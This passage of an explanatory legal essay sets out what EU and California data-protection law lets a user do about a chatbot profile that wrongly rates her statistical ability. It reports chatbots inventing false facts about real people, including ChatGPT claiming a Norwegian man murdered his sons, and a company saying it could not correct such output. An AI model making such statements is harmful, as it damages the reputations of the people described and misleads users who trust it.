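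Nowak's right to correct the script was narrower. The CJEU said that candidates can't use this right to replace wrong answers with right ones, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and a script is meant to record what someone knew on the day. A script would be inaccurate if, for example, the examining body had mixed it up with someone else's, or if a comment didn't correctly record what the examiner thought.

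The chat log, like Nowak's answers, is accurate, because the biologist did ask those basic questions. But the label is used to choose the level of her next explanation, and for that purpose it is wrong. The company could argue that the label, like a comment on an exam script, accurately records what its system concluded. No EU court appears to have decided between these arguments for a chatbot's profile, but the first seems stronger, because the company keeps the label to act on it, and a record of the system's past opinions is of little use to anyone.

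A probability is harder to dispute. If 70 out of every 100 people who ask her three questions are beginners, "70% likely to be a beginner" is a correct statement about people who ask those questions, even though she isn't a beginner. The profiling guidelines adopted by the EU's data-protection authorities in 2018 give a similar example, in which a surgery's computer puts a patient in a group at higher risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never becomes ill, but the patient can add a statement to it. The biologist has a better argument than the patient once she has told the company that she teaches statistics. Given everything the company has been told, 70% is then no longer the right estimate, so the entry is at least incomplete.

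The ICO, the United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, advises that a recorded opinion is hard to call inaccurate if the record clearly shows that it is an opinion and whose it is. A company could therefore protect itself by storing "the system estimates that this user has low statistical ability". That wording is more honest than stating the estimate as fact, but a model that reads it may well write the same simple explanations.

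A later case, *Deldits* (2025), suggests how much proof the biologist would need. A refugee in Hungary asked the authorities to correct the gender recorded in the asylum register. The Court again judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, and held that the authorities could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but could not require surgery. By the same logic, a company could probably ask the biologist for some evidence that she teaches statistics, but demanding a certificate would seem excessive when the data only sets the level of an explanation.

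If the company still refuses, she can have her own statement added to the data. A chatbot could take the statement into account in its answers even while the label remains, whereas nobody may ever read one in a paper file.

### When must a company explain its reasoning?

The GDPR gives people stronger rights when a computer alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 generally forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

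The CJEU has interpreted both provisions broadly in cases about credit. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested the company might explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

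An explanation such as "You asked three introductory questions in one week" would show the biologist how the label arose and what had gone wrong. But writing her a simpler paragraph probably does not affect her significantly, so she has no clear right to an explanation. She would have one if a university used the same label to reject her from a course.

### Amendments under negotiation

These parts of the GDPR are still in force as adopted, but the European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament settles its own position.

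The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, and the Council refused. That change would have mattered little to someone with a named chatbot account, because the company can identify its customer. The proposed limits on access requests matter more. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that companies could refuse or charge for requests they considered abusive or excessive. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. Someone who only wants to see their profile should be safe under that wording. The draft would also let a company automate a decision that a human could have made. None of these proposals would change the right to correction.

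The Council's position also makes it easier to process personal data for AI on the ground of legitimate interests. noyb, a privacy campaign group that opposes the change, argues in *AI* (2026) that such processing would become lawful almost automatically. The more cautious June draft kept an exception for cases where the person's interests outweigh the company's. Either way, users would keep the right to object, which may become their main way of stopping a profile they dislike.

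### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argue that European law protects the data people provide much better than the inferences companies draw from it, and they call these inferences "economy class" personal data. They think correcting inferences one by one is not enough. Their proposed right would cover high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify and used in important decisions.

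Before using such an inference, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant to the purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

The reliability test would be hard for profiles of knowledge to pass. In *RecQuest*, the best method of judging what people knew from their conversations was right only about half the time, and a company with similar results would struggle to justify using them to place students. But even a statistically reliable method that is right about 95% of people can be wrong about the biologist, so in her case the right to challenge the inference afterwards matters more.

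One reply to the proposal is that existing law already covers much of it. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly and accurately, and to be able to show that they comply. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since added a fairly strong right to an explanation. The reply is weaker for inferences that don't lead to a significant decision, because the right to an explanation doesn't cover them.

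Another worry is that the law would cover too much. Nadezhda Purtova warned in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that a very broad concept of personal data could make the GDPR unworkable. A chatbot might draw hundreds of conclusions about one person, and a company can't justify each of them carefully. Wachter and Mittelstadt partly avoid this problem by limiting their proposed right to high-risk inferences, but that right usually wouldn't cover a label that only sets the level of an explanation.

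### Complaints that chatbots state false facts

Regulators have dealt more with a related problem, in which chatbots make false statements about people based on what the model learned in training. In April 2024, noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) announced a complaint to the Austrian regulator. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date. It could block answers about him only by blocking other information as well.

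A more serious case followed in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the invented part more believable. OpenAI later updated ChatGPT so that it stopped repeating the story, but noyb maintained its complaint that the company had breached the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

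Neither complaint seems to have produced a published decision, but regulators have taken a position on the general question. A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024 that warning users about possible mistakes is not enough to meet the accuracy requirement, because people are likely to believe ChatGPT's output about a person. Italy's regulator had already required OpenAI, as a condition of lifting its 2023 ban on ChatGPT, to let people have false statements corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. In Canada, four privacy authorities concluded in May 2026 that the initial development of ChatGPT broke federal and provincial privacy laws, according to the OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026).

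OpenAI's argument that correction is impossible would not help it much against the biologist, because her label is a line of text in a memory that the company can edit. Schrems's date of birth, by contrast, came from the model's weights.

### Emotions at work and in education

The EU's AI Act regulates some inferences whether or not they are accurate. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban mainly on the grounds that the science behind such systems is doubtful and that employees and students have little power to refuse.

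Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban is narrower than its wording suggests and covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture or the way someone types. It therefore applies to a tutor that detects frustration from a student's typing rhythm, but not to one that detects it from the words of the student's messages. The guidelines also treat the ban as covering schools that use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, so a European school that installed GuruTutor's gaze-based detector of mind wandering would be taking a considerable legal risk.

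Systems that recognise emotions elsewhere count as high-risk, as do systems that schools use to evaluate learning and steer what students do next. Their providers will have to meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments given final approval in June postponed them to December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions, and the ban on inferring emotions remains.

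### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, including their "intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". The law would apply to the biologist's label without her having to argue about whether it is an opinion. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences a business generated internally, although the business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm.

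Since January 2023, Californians have also been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate information about them. The business weighs all the circumstances and can refuse if it finds that the information is more likely than not accurate. If it has no documentation for a disputed entry, the person's word may be enough. It can instead delete the entry if this doesn't harm the person. Under the regulations, a business should consider whether inaccurate data from a broker will later overwrite a correction. A chatbot that draws the same wrong conclusion again from old chats raises much the same problem.

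The right to delete is weaker because it covers information the business collected from the person, which arguably excludes inferences the business produced itself. The law also applies only to for-profit businesses above certain sizes, so it doesn't cover a public university's tutoring system.

### What the biologist could obtain

| What she wants | GDPR | AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
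| To see "low statistical ability" | Yes, normally within a month | No right | Yes, normally within 45 days |
| To learn why the system inferred it | The source of the data, but the reasoning only if the label leads to a significant decision | An explanation only of significant decisions that rely on a high-risk system | The sources of her data in general terms, and from 2027 the logic behind certain significant decisions |
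| To have it corrected | Probably, if it is stated as a fact; otherwise she can add a statement | No right | Yes, unless the business finds it is probably accurate |
| To stop advertisers using it | Yes, she can object to its use for direct marketing | No right | Yes, she can opt out of its sale or sharing for targeted advertising |

The AI Act gives her almost no protection because the label describes low ability, which is not an emotion, and she uses the chatbot at home. If a university used the label to decide which course she could take, its system would probably be high-risk under the Act.

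If the company refuses, in the EU she can complain to a regulator free of charge or go to court, though judging by the complaints about ChatGPT, a regulator may take years. In California she can complain, but only the state's privacy agency and its attorney general can enforce the right to correction.
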